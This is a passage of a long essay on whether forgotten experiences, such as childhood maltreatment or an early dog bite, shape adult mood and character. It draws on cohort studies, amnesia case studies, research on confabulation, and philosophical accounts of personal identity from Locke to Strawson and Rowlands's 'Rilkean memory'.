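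Some of the 173 people will have remembered their maltreatment and said nothing, out of shame or to protect a parent. How this affects the conclusion depends on how depressed they were. If a quarter of the 173 remembered and were as depressed as people whose maltreatment was both recorded and reported, with a ratio of 2.28, the other three quarters would have a ratio of only 1.07, and the evidence that recall matters would be stronger than it looks. But if that quarter said nothing because their childhood no longer troubled them, and had a ratio of 1, the rest would have a ratio of 1.49, the same as people who reported maltreatment that was not on record. Danese and Widom discuss only the first possibility.

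Others may remember what happened without thinking of it as maltreatment. A man who grew up on a street where every father used a belt may clearly remember being hit with one and still answer no when asked about abuse, or not think it worth mentioning. If many of the 173 people were like him, the study would show that people's judgements of their childhoods matter, but it would show little about forgetting. This would not undermine Danese and Widom's claim, which is about "subjective experience" and so covers both memory and judgement. But the possibility is a serious problem for anyone who cites their study to show that forgotten events have no effect.

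Severity is another problem. A child whose mother beat her every week for five years is more likely to remember it than a child who was assaulted once, and more likely to be depressed at forty. Reporters could therefore be less well than non-reporters even if remembering had no effect. Danese and Widom acknowledge that they did not take into account the severity or duration of the maltreatment, or the child's age, which matters because adults remember little from their first few years (infantile amnesia). A better comparison would be between people whose court files describe similar treatment at similar ages, some of whom recall it and some of whom don't.

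Low mood can also affect who reports maltreatment. Coleman and colleagues' review describes evidence that depressed people attend to and recall more negative material. Suppose that 200 people have court records of childhood maltreatment and all remember it equally well. Of these, 80 (40 per cent) are depressed, compared with 25 per cent of similar people who were not maltreated. If 90 per cent of the depressed people and 60 per cent of the others report the maltreatment, 144 people will report it, and half of them will be depressed. Of the 56 who don't report it, only 8 (14 per cent) will be depressed. Unreported maltreatment would look harmless, even protective, although maltreatment had raised the rate of depression and forgetting had played no part.

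The follow-up partly addresses this problem, because Danese and Widom could adjust for any depression or anxiety that people had suffered up to the first interview. Among those with both a record and a report, the ratio for depression fell only from 2.28 to 1.93, and for anxiety from 2.30 to 2.19. Earlier illness therefore doesn't seem to explain most of their later illness. The adjustment may even remove too much, if painful memories had already made some of them ill before they were 29. Among those with a report and no record, the ratio for depression fell only from 1.49 to 1.34, which was enough to make it non-significant, and the ratio for anxiety hardly changed. Danese and Widom nevertheless say that earlier illness explained the association in this group.

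A parent with a mental illness may be more likely to neglect a child and may also pass on an inherited risk of illness. This would raise the rate of illness among everyone with a court record, including those who report nothing, so it cannot explain why that last group seems relatively well. If anything, it means that less of their ratio of 1.37 is due to the maltreatment. However, a child may inherit a tendency to notice threats and dwell on them, and later both report more maltreatment and become depressed more often. In that case, remembering would be a sign of vulnerability rather than a cause of illness, and helping people think differently about their memories might do less good than Danese and Widom hope.

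The comparison group may also include people with forgotten maltreatment, since most cases never reach a court. This would raise the group's rate of depression and make people with a record and no report look healthier by comparison. Danese and Widom reply that such errors would not matter, because the two groups had a similar course of illness. But undetected cases would help make the groups similar, so the similarity is not evidence that such cases were rare.

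### Does it depend on what researchers measure?

As a group, people with a court record had 1.67 times as many episodes of depression as people without one. To find out how much of such a difference maltreatment causes, researchers use comparisons that partly control for genes and family background, such as between twins when only one was maltreated. *Childhood Maltreatment and Mental Health Problems*, a meta-analysis of 34 studies with 54,646 participants, reports that these methods reduced the standardised difference in mental health problems between maltreated and other people from 0.56 to 0.31. If problems follow a bell curve, 0.31 means the average maltreated person has more of them than about 62 per cent of other people. Maltreatment probably does some harm, but other risks account for much of the original difference.

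The effect was almost the same for prospective measures (0.29) as for retrospective ones (0.32). This seems to conflict with the idea that only reported maltreatment does harm, but none of the studies separated the effects of the two measures. Without the Romanian adoptees, the prospective figure was 0.25. If fewer than half of the maltreated people in the remaining studies would report it as adults, as in Baldwin and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis, and only those people were harmed, the effect on them would have to be over 0.5 to produce that average. This is possible, since people with both a record and a report did worst in the Midwest cohort. A smaller effect on them, combined with some effect on those who report nothing, could also produce the same average.

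Intelligence and related abilities show a different pattern from depression. *Objective and subjective experiences of childhood maltreatment*, a 2024 paper by Danese and Widom on the same cohort, reports that people with court records of maltreatment did worse on tests of verbal and non-verbal intelligence, executive function (planning and self-control) and processing speed. This difference was found only for neglect. People who reported maltreatment did no worse than those who did not.

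So a documented history can predict something about an adult that her own account doesn't, but this doesn't prove that neglect lowered anyone's scores. Hedrih notes in *Childhood maltreatment linked to greater cognitive difficulties than previously thought* (2024) that children with cognitive difficulties may be at greater risk of maltreatment. King's College London's *Childhood maltreatment is associated with greater cognitive difficulties than previously thought* lists family poverty, the transmission of cognitive difficulties within families, and a lack of stimulation as possible explanations. If lack of stimulation is the cause, the harm came from experiences the children never had, as it may have with the Romanian adoptees' smaller brains.

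The bodily effects of maltreatment may depend on what happened, and the emotional effects on what people remember. Long-lasting inflammation would be a good test of this, because it can be measured in the blood without relying on anyone's account of her childhood. *Evidence of individual differences in the long-term social, psychological, and cognitive consequences* compares 63 people in Hong Kong who had a medical diagnosis of maltreatment with 63 matched people who did not. The maltreated group had higher levels of two substances involved in inflammation, interleukin-6 and interleukin-10. But the comparison doesn't separate people who remembered the maltreatment from those who had forgotten it.

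Self-reported abuse has also been linked to inflammation. *Adverse childhood experiences and adult inflammation* found that people in midlife who reported physical abuse in childhood had 17.6 per cent more C-reactive protein, another marker of inflammation, than those who did not. After adjustment for other adversities, the difference was 14.5 per cent, and its confidence interval just included zero. *The association of child maltreatment and systemic inflammation in adulthood* (Kerr, McDonald and Minnis, 2021) reviewed 44 studies, whose findings conflicted and whose methods differed too much for the results to be combined. The evidence therefore doesn't support a simple division between body and mood. If a forgotten beating did cause lifelong inflammation, that would be more like a fever from an infected dog bite than a fear of dogs, unless the inflammation depended on what the person had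 felt.

None of these outcomes is a character trait. In the follow-up, a person counted as depressed if her symptoms in the past week passed a cut-off, and her score might have been very different a month later. Antisocial personality disorder comes closest, because it concerns how someone treats other people over many years. King's College London reports that people who recalled maltreatment were more than five times as likely to develop behavioural problems of this kind. But most character traits are not disorders. A woman whose father beat her before she was three might keep her distance from people all her life, and never lend money or ask for help, without meeting the criteria for any diagnosis in the interview.

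## Knowing one's own character without remembering how it formed

People can know they have a trait without knowing where it came from. A woman whose father beat her before she was three may know that she keeps people at a distance and have no idea why. People can also be unaware of the trait itself. Another woman may be just as distant but think of herself as warm and open.

Psychologists have tested whether people need to remember how they have behaved in order to know their own character. They asked people with amnesia to rate themselves on lists of trait words, then compared the answers with ratings by people who know them well. If self-knowledge depended entirely on such memories, someone who had lost them all could describe her own character only by guessing.

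### Rating oneself without memories

*Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., an 18-year-old student who hit her head in a fall early in her second term at college. Five days later, the researchers read her 24 ordinary words, such as "car" and "lonely", and asked her to recall an event from the past six months related to each. She could not recall any, while three other students recalled one for 96 per cent of the words. She still knew facts about her first term, such as which classes she had taken and her friends' names.

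W.J. then rated how well 80 traits described her at college, choosing from "not at all", "somewhat", "quite a bit" and "definitely". Her boyfriend rated her on the same list. Four weeks later, when her memories had come back, she rated herself again.

D.B. was 78 when his heart stopped during a game of basketball, leaving his brain short of oxygen. He never regained his memories. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, found that he could not recall a single event from any period of his life. He answered 42 per cent of factual questions about himself correctly, compared with 92 per cent for two healthy people of his age. D.B. and his daughter each rated themselves and each other on 60 traits.

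| Ratings compared | Correlation | Same correlation in healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| W.J. on herself, during and after her amnesia | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| W.J. on herself and her boyfriend on her | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| D.B. on himself, a week apart | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| D.B. on himself and his daughter on him | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| D.B. on his daughter and she on herself | 0.23 | 0.61 |

Both patients described themselves about as consistently as healthy people do, and their descriptions matched those given by someone close to them about as well. The memory tests upset D.B. so much that the researchers sometimes had to stop, but he seemed to enjoy rating his traits. He even explained some of his answers with generalisations such as "I always try to be considerate to others", but he never mentioned a particular time he had been considerate.

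W.J. and D.B. may simply have been describing the people they had been for years. K.C. is a more interesting case because his injury changed his character. A motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed almost all of his hippocampus and caused other damage, leaving him unable to recall anything he had ever done. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he had been an extroverted thrill-seeker and became tranquil and reserved.

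In 1993 the psychologist Endel Tulving reported that K.C. had rated himself twice on a list of traits. His two sets of ratings agreed on 78 per cent of the traits, and his ratings agreed with his mother's ratings of him on 73 per cent. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because two people who each said yes to 70 per cent of the traits at random would agree on 58 per cent of them. But in a review of such cases, *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (2016), Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues add that K.C.'s ratings resembled his mother's description of his present personality, not her description of his earlier one. He had apparently learned that he was now quiet, although he couldn't remember ever having been quiet.

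All three patients had grown up with normal memory, which could have helped them form an idea of themselves. People with developmental amnesia have had very poor episodic memory since early in life, though they learn facts fairly well. *Temporal Self-Appraisal in Developmental Amnesia* (Halilova, 2019) summarises a 2013 study by Picard and colleagues of two such people, whose views of themselves were coherent and mostly no different from other people's, though slightly more flattering.

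Halilova studied H.C., a woman with the same condition. Like most people, H.C. believed that her personality had changed more in recent years than it would in the years to come, and she rated her present self as more socially competent than her past self. She therefore has a normal sense of having developed as a person, including the usual bias in her own favour, although she can recall hardly any of the events through which she developed. These findings describe how H.C. sees herself, and a normal self-image may still be inaccurate.

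### Summaries of one's own behaviour

According to Klein and his colleagues, people can judge whether they are kind in two ways. They can search their memory for kind and unkind acts and work out the answer each time, or they can look up an answer they have already worked out, such as "usually kind". Klein (2012), in *The sense of diachronic personal identity*, describes these ready-made answers as a fast-access database of trait summaries. On this account, the brain derives the summaries from particular events but stores them separately, so they could survive when the events can no longer be recalled.

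The imaginary animal that stored only the number and average of its encounters with dogs kept a similar summary. But its average determined how it behaved, whereas a trait summary describes how a person behaves, so it can become wrong when the behavior changes. For example, a man can go on believing that he is patient long after he has stopped being so.

Experiments on people with healthy memories had already provided some evidence for summaries. Some participants judged whether a trait described them, while others did an unrelated task with the same word. Everyone then recalled an occasion on which they had shown the trait. Those who had just judged themselves were no faster than the others, so they had probably not thought of such occasions while judging. However, the experiments might have been too insensitive to detect memories that came to mind briefly, so Klein and his colleagues turned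 to people who had no such memories.

The theory needs an addition to explain D.B.'s case. If trait summaries are ordinary facts, his poor memory for facts should have damaged them, as it seems to have damaged his knowledge of his daughter. Klein and colleagues therefore suggest that knowledge of one's own traits may be stored separately from other facts. That would explain the results, but one man and two healthy people of his age are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

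### Other ways to get the ratings right

The patients might have given a flattering description that would fit almost anyone. To check this, Klein and colleagues compared D.B.'s self-ratings with the ratings the two healthy people had received from their children. The average correlation was 0.30 (9 per cent shared variance), less than half the correlation with his own daughter's ratings of him (41 per cent shared variance). A generic description of an elderly parent therefore explains some of the agreement, but not most of it. D.B. also said that 14 undesirable traits applied to him at least somewhat, including "prejudiced" and "ungrateful". W.J. accepted 19, including "boring", and denied that she was polite.

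W.J. might also have relied on what she still remembered from school. Her ratings of herself as she had been at school correlated 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college, while the two sets of college ratings correlated 0.74 with each other. Klein and colleagues conclude that during her amnesia she knew something about her college self in particular. But the difference between these correlations was significant only in a one-sided test, and they acknowledge that trait words may have prompted memories that words like "car" did not.

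This objection is weaker in the case of D.B., who recalled nothing from any period. Memories of events that he could not recall could still have influenced his ratings, and *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, which defends the theory of summaries, concedes that nobody has conclusively ruled this out.

K.C. may also have learned about his character from other people. If his mother had remarked for ten years on how quiet he had become, he could have learned this as a fact, as the patient GA learned that his mother was dead. His agreement with her would then partly reflect her own opinion. He would still know something true about himself without remembering how he had behaved, but he would have learned it from her rather than from his own behaviour, as the theory of summaries suggests he did. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking for ratings from someone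 who met K.C. only after his accident and had never discussed his character with him or his family.

Juskenaite and colleagues propose that the patients may have judged their traits through "introspective computation" rather than by retrieving stored knowledge. A person can find out whether she is independent, for example, by imagining a problem and noticing whether she feels inclined to solve it herself or ask for help. The woman who is afraid of dogs could do the same by imagining a large one trotting towards her. She would feel uneasy and infer from that feeling that she is afraid of dogs, even with no memory of any dog and no stored belief about herself.

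This explains why D.B. could describe himself but not his daughter, since he could not infer her reactions from his own. It also explains how K.C. could describe a personality he acquired after losing the ability to remember events. If this explanation is right, patients whose personality has just changed should be able to describe the change straight away, before they or anyone around them has had time to learn about it. Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this.

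### Descriptions that go out of date

*Who Are You?* reports less favourable results from seven people with severe amnesia after damage to the inner temporal lobes. They filled in a standard personality questionnaire repeatedly over a year. Their answers were stable but differed from their caregivers' ratings of them. The gap shrank when the caregivers rated the patients as they had been before the amnesia, which suggests that the patients were describing the people they used to be.

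Juskenaite and colleagues discuss a similar case, K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Her ratings of herself matched her family's account of her before the disease, but not how her daughter and her carer saw her now. She could still describe her daughter's character, but not that of the carer, whom she had known for two and a half years. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes the contrast with K.C. to memory for facts, which was almost intact in K.C. and badly impaired in K.R. On this view, a person who can no longer learn facts keeps her old summaries and cannot revise them.

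These out-of-date descriptions are a problem for introspective computation, because a person who consults her present inclinations should describe her present self. Juskenaite and colleagues reply that K.R. may have imagined her own behaviour correctly but failed to see how it would seem to others. A woman who imagines snapping at a nurse will not call herself rude if she thinks the nurse deserved it. They also point out that people with early frontotemporal dementia have no major memory problems, yet are usually unaware of dramatic changes in their personality. The theory of summaries, in turn, does not easily explain the self-ratings of a group of patients with early Alzheimer's, which did not match their relatives' view of them, either as they were now or as they had been.

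A person might well use both methods, and the existing cases can't show which one mattered more. They make it unlikely that we need to recall particular events to know roughly what we are like, but they are much weaker evidence that this knowledge keeps up with changes in character. In 2012 Klein wrote that he and his colleagues had yet to find a patient who could not report their traits reliably and accurately, but this is true of K.R. only if an accurate description of her former self counts.

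Amnesia does affect some people's self-knowledge. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes S.G., who lost his memory of the past after his brain was short of oxygen and who was less certain than other people about his own traits. Judging whether a word fits is also easier than coming up with a description of oneself. Halilova cites a study in which eight people with amnesia completed sentences beginning "I am". They were less likely than healthy people to include traits among their most important answers, and they gave fewer supporting facts.

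### Explaining where a trait came from

None of these researchers tested whether the patients knew how they had become considerate or reserved. Healthy people often have an explanation for how they developed such traits. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued, in "Telling More Than We Can Know", that when people explain their own responses, they mostly infer the causes from what seems plausible.

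In a well-known study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but almost four times as many people chose the one on the far right as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position when asked for a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

Another experiment shows more clearly where such answers come from. Students read a file about a woman applying for a job, then judged how likeable and intelligent she was, among other things. The researchers varied details of the file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview, to measure how much each detail affected the judgements. Except when judging intelligence, the students were poor at saying which details had influenced them. Their answers closely resembled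 those of other people who had never seen the file and guessed how such details would affect someone. Apparently the students were also guessing, using the same common-sense ideas.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that these experiments ask people for something they could not know. Each shopper sees one row of stockings once, but the effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers' choices. Ben Newell and David Shanks added in 2014 that position may have affected the choices indirectly. If people examine the stockings from left to right and tend to favour the pair they looked at most recently when they see no difference, a shopper who says she chose the last pair because it seemed the best may be reporting the immediate cause correctly.

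Both objections are reasonable, and they make the shoppers look less foolish, but they are little help to someone trying to explain her own character. The woman who is afraid of dogs has had only one childhood, just as each shopper saw only one row of stockings. She can correctly say that she crosses the road because dogs frighten her, but knowing this immediate cause does not tell her why they frighten her.

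In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and explained choices they had not made, so the researchers knew these explanations were wrong. Some pointed to features that only the wrong face had. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account without realising that it is false. Since people can do this within seconds of a choice, it would be unsurprising if they also gave wrong explanations of something that happened forty years ago.

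### How much a story proves

Such explanations are sometimes right. If being bitten is a common cause of fear of dogs, people who blame a bite will often be right, even if they are only guessing. But they may also blame a bite when something else caused the fear.

Suppose that a group of adults are afraid of dogs, that their parents have told all of them about a bite in infancy, and that the bite really caused the fear in half of them. If 90 per cent of those whose fear came from the bite blame it, and so do 80 per cent of the others, then the chance that someone who blames the bite is right is

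0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

Hearing her explanation has raised the probability that it is true only from 50 to 53 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the others had blamed the bite, the probability would have risen to 82 per cent. Her confidence would be further evidence only if people with true explanations were more confident than people with false ones, and a plausible story can make someone confident whether or not it is true.

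People can also attribute their traits only to events they know about. If nobody has told the woman about the bite, she may trace her fear to something she remembers, such as a film she saw at nine or a dog that chased her bicycle when she was twelve. People surveyed about what made them the way they are will therefore give remembered events too much credit and forgotten ones too little, so these surveys can't measure how often forgotten experience shapes character.

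People may sometimes explain a change in their character that never happened. Halilova describes research suggesting that people adjust their view of their past selves to feel better about their present ones, which could create an illusion of change. A man who wrongly believes that he was selfish at twenty may credit his generosity to the birth of his daughter, when he was just as generous before she was born. Even if he remembers the birth accurately, an old friend or old letters could show that he is wrong about its effect on him.

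A person's explanation of her own disposition deserves more trust if it rests on something only she could have noticed. For example, she may remember that she used to pet the neighbour's dog and first felt afraid the day after it bit her. But if a stranger who knew the same facts would have given the same explanation, hers adds almost nothing to those facts.

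## Whether a forgotten past is still memory and makes people who they are

If the woman is right that the bite made her afraid of dogs, her fear might be her body's memory of an event she has forgotten. The forgotten bite might also help to make her the person she is. Either claim could be true without the other, and the philosopher Mark Rowlands defends a version of both.

### Rilkean memory

Rainer Maria Rilke wrote that a poet needs many memories but must also be able to forget them, because they produce poems only when they "have changed into our very blood, into glance and gesture". Rowlands (2015), in *Rilkean Memory*, named a form of memory after him that he thought other philosophers had overlooked. He explains how it arises in The Brains Blog's *Memory and the Self*, a summary of his later book. A person first has an ordinary episodic memory. What she remembers fades until nothing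 is left, but the act of remembering survives in a changed form. The result is either embodied, as a bodily or behavioural disposition, or affective, as a mood or feeling. If the woman once remembered the bite, her habit of crossing the road could be an embodied Rilkean memory, and her unease in a street where a dog is barking could be an affective one.

Rowlands's affective example is Mole in *The Wind in the Willows*. McCarroll (2017) retells the scene in *Over and Beyond our Episodic Memories*. A smell stops Mole on a walk and tugs at him before he knows what it is, and then he recognises it as the smell of his old home. McCarroll suggests that the content was available all along and only briefly inaccessible. If so, Mole's memory was dormant, and his feeling was the beginning of recall rather than what remains after a memory has gone, though he could not have told which it was from the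 feeling alone.

McCarroll prefers an example from the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. A company erases all Joel's memories of his former girlfriend. The next day he feels an urge he can't explain to skip work and take the train to Montauk, where they first met. Because the example is fictional, it can only illustrate the idea. It also doesn't quite fit, because an urge to go to one particular place seems to preserve some information about the past, and Rilkean memories are supposed to have no content.

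Rowlands argues convincingly that Rilkean memories are not procedural, because they are not knowledge of how to do anything. People can be good or bad at playing the cello, but not at being afraid of dogs. Rilkean memories are not declarative either, because a mood or a way of walking can't be true or false. They also differ from repressed memories in Freud's sense, which come from unpleasant experiences, because a happy summer could also leave a Rilkean memory.

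Rowlands's reasons for denying that these states are implicit memories are weaker. He has trouble finding a sense of "implicit" that covers them, though he doesn't rule one out. According to McCarroll, this is because they have no content and no close relation to explicit memories. But psychologists' usual definition of implicit memory requires neither, and the woman's habit of crossing the road meets it. A psychologist could therefore accept everything Rowlands says about how these states arise and still classify them as implicit memories that used to be episodic.

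### The runner's gait

Rowlands's main example of an embodied Rilkean memory is a runner with bad knees who developed an odd gait to avoid pain. Years later he still runs this way, although he no longer remembers the pain. Rowlands thinks the gait may be a form of memory, and that it could only have developed through episodic memories of the pain. This makes some sense, because each pain was brief but the gait took time to develop, so something had to carry the effect of one painful run to the next. McCarroll interprets the idea as being that episodic memory preserves an experience long enough for it to become fixed in the body.

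The philosopher Kourken Michaelian objects, in a *Book Review* (2018) of *Memory and the Self*, that conditioning could have changed the gait without any episodic memory. The rule that described an animal's encounters with dogs can show how. Suppose that the runner's brain gives each way of running a value V, which starts at 0, and that after each run it changes the value of the stride he used:

V ← V + 0.5(r − V),

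where r is −1 if the run hurt and 0 if it didn't. He always uses the stride with the higher value. He runs in his usual way, it hurts, and the value of his usual stride falls to −0.5. Next time he therefore turns his foot out. This doesn't hurt, so the value of the new stride stays at 0, and he goes on using it. When his knee heals, the old stride would be painless again, but he never tries it, so its value stays at −0.5. The gait has outlasted the injury. His brain has stored two numbers, and neither is a memory of a particular run.

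H.M.'s mirror tracing shows that people can adjust their movements over several days without episodic memory of the earlier attempts. This doesn't establish how a healthy runner acquires a gait, since he probably remembers the pain for months and may remind himself before each run to turn his foot out. But Rowlands's claim that the gait could not have developed without such memories looks false.

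Rowlands might reply that the runner must at least have kept the pain in mind for a moment to change his next stride. Michaelian answers that this would be short-term memory, whereas Rowlands treats episodic memory as long-term. Michaelian also doubts that the act of remembering survives in the gait. When the runner recalls a painful run, he retrieves or reconstructs what happened, but he does neither when he turns his foot out. This objection is more serious because it would apply even if episodic memories had helped produce the gait.

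Some other examples of Rilkean memory may not involve learning at all. In *Mark Rowlands*, a sympathetic review of the book, Trakas (2017) offers two of her own: a curved spine from sitting badly while writing as a child, and a loud voice from talking with parents who spoke too loudly. Her voice depends on what she heard, but her spine would have curved in the same way whatever she had felt, so it is closer to a concussion than to a fear of dogs. The runner's gait is like her voice only if pain caused it, because a knee too stiff to bend would have made him run oddly even if it were numb.

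### Does it matter whether the disposition is a memory?

Rowlands is happy for people to call these states "Rilkean post-memories" instead of memories, provided they accept that the states connect a person to her own past. On his view they do so because each one is defined by the episodic memory it developed from. Two runners with identical gaits would have different Rilkean memories if different injuries had caused their gaits, and a third who had copied his coach might have none. Similarly, a genuine banknote may differ from a perfect forgery only in where it was printed.

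But McCarroll asks how anyone could tell whether a disposition came from an episodic memory or directly from the experience, since no content remains to trace it by. The woman's fear is a Rilkean memory only if she formed an episodic memory of the bite at the age of two and her fear developed from that memory. She will probably never know whether this happened. The patient Boswell preferred a kind person he could not recognise, but he had apparently never formed episodic memories of their meetings, so on this definition his preference was not a Rilkean memory. A healthy person who had remembered the kindness for a year and then forgotten it might have exactly the same preference, and hers would be a Rilkean memory. This difference hardly matters to the question of whether experience can shape people who have no retrievable record of it.

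Rowlands requires an episodic origin because he thinks only episodic memories are specific enough to one person to help make her who she is. Many people know the same facts or have the same skills. Trakas replies that even episodic memories would not distinguish identical twins who remembered only things they did together. She thinks the twins would differ in how the events had affected each of them. McCarroll concludes that lived experience, rather than memories of it, makes us who we are. He suggests that Rilkean memory may belong to a broader category of habitual body memory, which philosophers such as Edward Casey and Thomas Fuchs had already used to explain how a person's character and style persist. That seems the better way to classify it. The woman's fear can result from her own past without retaining any information about it, whether or not she ever remembered the bite.

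McCarroll also describes a man with dementia whose carers woke him at nine every morning and found him grumpy and apathetic. They later learned that he had been a milkman and used to get up at four. Once the staff let him get up earlier and have breakfast with the night shift, his behaviour changed completely. McCarroll thinks this might be a Rilkean memory, but years of early mornings could have formed the habit directly, or the man may always have been an early riser who chose a job that suited him. The staff could help him without knowing which explanation was right, but they needed to know about his job, which he apparently could not tell them himself. Waissbluth Kingma's *Memoria rilkeana en la filosofía de la enfermedad del Alzheimer* discusses autonomy and decision-making in people with Alzheimer's disease, and proposes using Rowlands's idea to broaden how we think about their memory.

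### A person's style

In another post for The Brains Blog, Rowlands answers the second question by comparing personal style with literary style. A reader who knows Dickens well could recognise an undiscovered work of his by its style. Similarly, someone who heard how an unnamed acquaintance had behaved in a difficult situation, charging in or holding back, might guess who it was. Rowlands thinks Rilkean memories contribute a great deal to this personal style. A mood that lasts long enough becomes a character trait, and such traits help to hold a person together when many of her memories are missing or wrong. He had seen something like this in his wife's grandfather, who had Alzheimer's disease but still seemed to him to be there as a person.

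Michaelian finds the comparison puzzling. Style can unite a novel with missing chapters because it is a way of presenting the story, but an odd gait doesn't present anything. Trakas adds that a person's style may explain how other people recognise him, but not his own sense of being the same person he was. To explain that, Rowlands relies on episodic memories, in which the person remembering is always somehow present. This is a weakness, since he aimed to show what holds people together when such memories are lost.

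The traits by which relatives recognise someone may not come from experience. A cheerful baby may become a cheerful old man whatever happens in between. Rowlands accepts that not every habit or mood is a Rilkean memory, so recognising someone by his manner isn't evidence that forgotten experience produced it.

### Locke's forgotten actions and Reid's general

John Locke gave the best-known account of how memory makes someone the same person, in a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. For Locke, a person is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. Her identity extends as far back as her consciousness can reach to past actions and thoughts. Locke distinguished the person from the "man", the living human being. He argued that if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body, bringing consciousness of the prince's past life,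 the result would be the same person as the prince, though everyone else would take him for the cobbler.

Locke also considered someone who has permanently lost all memory of part of his life. Locke says he is the same man who did those things, but not the same person. On this account, the woman's consciousness can arguably still reach the bite if the right cue could bring it back, but if the record is lost, the bite happened to the same human being and not to the same person. (Leibniz disagreed, because he thought unconscious traces of the past were enough to make someone the same individual.) Locke's view still allows the bite to affect her now. It implies that something that happened to a different person made her afraid of dogs, which sounds odd but isn't contradictory, since other people's experiences often affect us through what they do.

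Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning that it concerns responsibility, reward and punishment. If waking Socrates and sleeping Socrates shared no consciousness, he wrote, punishing one for the thoughts of the other would be like punishing a man for what his twin had done. Courts do punish people for things they did when drunk and can't remember. Locke thought they do so because they can't tell real ignorance from pretended ignorance, and that on the Day of Judgement no one would have to answer for what he knows nothing of.

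Suppose a man bullied his younger brother as a boy, has forgotten all of it, and still bullies weaker people. On Locke's account, we can't hold him responsible for what he did to his brother, but we can for what he did to a colleague last week, even if he would not have done it without those years of practice on his brother. His forgotten past affects his responsibility only through what he does now and can remember doing.

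In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid showed that Locke's criterion leads to a contradiction. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag, and late in life he becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging when he captures the flag, but the general remembers only capturing the flag and has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's criterion, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy. But the general is no longer conscious of the flogging, so by the same criterion he is not the same person as the boy.

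The usual repair is to allow chains of memories, so that the general is the same person as the boy because he remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy. Such a chain might also connect the woman to the child who was bitten, if at three she could remember being two, at six being four, and so on. However, this repair means giving up Locke's view of responsibility, because the general is the person who robbed the orchard even though he knows nothing about it. Even with the repair, it makes no difference to the general's identity whether the flogging left him honest, resentful or unchanged.

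### Parfit's wider connections

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), counted memory as one of many psychological connections between a person and her earlier self. She is also connected to that self if she carries out an intention she formed then, or still has a belief, desire or character trait she had then. Parfit called two people on successive days strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman may have few direct connections to herself at two, but a chain of strong connections from each day to the next links her to that child.

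This account applies easily to many people with amnesia. On his second day of mirror tracing, H.M. did not remember the first, but he still had most of the same beliefs, tastes and habits, as well as a new skill. Parfit would have no reason to say that a different person had traced the stars the day before.

Lasting traits are therefore part of what connects a person to her past, even if she has forgotten how she acquired them. But on this account, it doesn't matter whether experience formed them. The woman's fear of dogs connects her to herself at three because she had it then and has it now, and a shyness she was born with would connect her just as well. Showing that the bite itself is part of who she is would require a further argument.

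The experience must also have been her own, which raised a problem about the copy of Davidson that a machine built from a scan. If Davidson is still alive, he and his copy are two people, so they can't both be the person who was a child before the scan. Parfit thought this hardly matters, because what we have reason to care about is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever produces them. The copy has both. On that view, the copy's fear of dogs is related to Davidson's childhood in almost every way that counts, although the childhood isn't strictly the copy's own. People who think the same body or brain has to continue for a person to survive will see a much larger difference between Davidson and the copy.

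### Stories and musicians

Marya Schechtman argued in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that most of this debate answers the wrong question for someone worried about who she is. Locke, Reid and Parfit ask what makes a person at one time the same as a person at another, which Schechtman calls the reidentification question. Her characterisation question is which actions, experiences and traits are really a given person's own. She answered that a person makes them her own by including them in a story of her life. The story must fit the basic facts about the world, and the person must be able to explain parts of it when asked.

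On this early version, the woman's fear could be less fully her own than her love of gardening, if she can explain how gardening became important to her but not why dogs frighten her. *Against Narrativity*, by Strawson, quotes Schechtman as saying that someone needs an "explicit narrative" to develop fully as a person, though she never required people to write autobiographies or keep reciting their stories to themselves. In her 2007 reply to him, she allowed that the narrative could be largely implicit. A person has to understand herself as continuing through time and recognise that her past actions affect what she owes and can expect now, but she needn't think of her life as a story.

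The woman easily meets this weaker requirement. She can say that she has always been afraid of dogs, and plan accordingly, without mentioning the bite. If she blames the fear on a film she saw at nine, her story will include the fear but get its cause wrong. The rule that a story must fit the facts would exclude the film only if someone could find out that it was not the cause.

Galen Strawson denies both that people naturally experience their lives as stories and that they should. He describes himself as Episodic, meaning he has little sense that the self he is now was there in the more distant past. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up at him, but he doesn't feel that it happened to the self now remembering it. He does know that it happened to the human being Galen Strawson. He thinks the past can be alive in the present without being alive as the past, so being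 Episodic doesn't cut him off from his own past. Years of practice can shape how musicians play without their explicitly remembering it, and he thinks ethical development works the same way. He supports this by quoting the passage from Rilke that Rowlands would later use.

The musicians are a good example of how practice can affect people without being recalled, and evidence from amnesia supports this. Strawson's step from music to ethics is more doubtful, because he gives little argument for it. A pianist usually knows that she has practised. She can hear that she rushes the difficult bars, guess that she learned them too fast, and practise them again slowly. But a man who grew suspicious of people before he was three may not notice his suspicion, because other people just seem untrustworthy to him.

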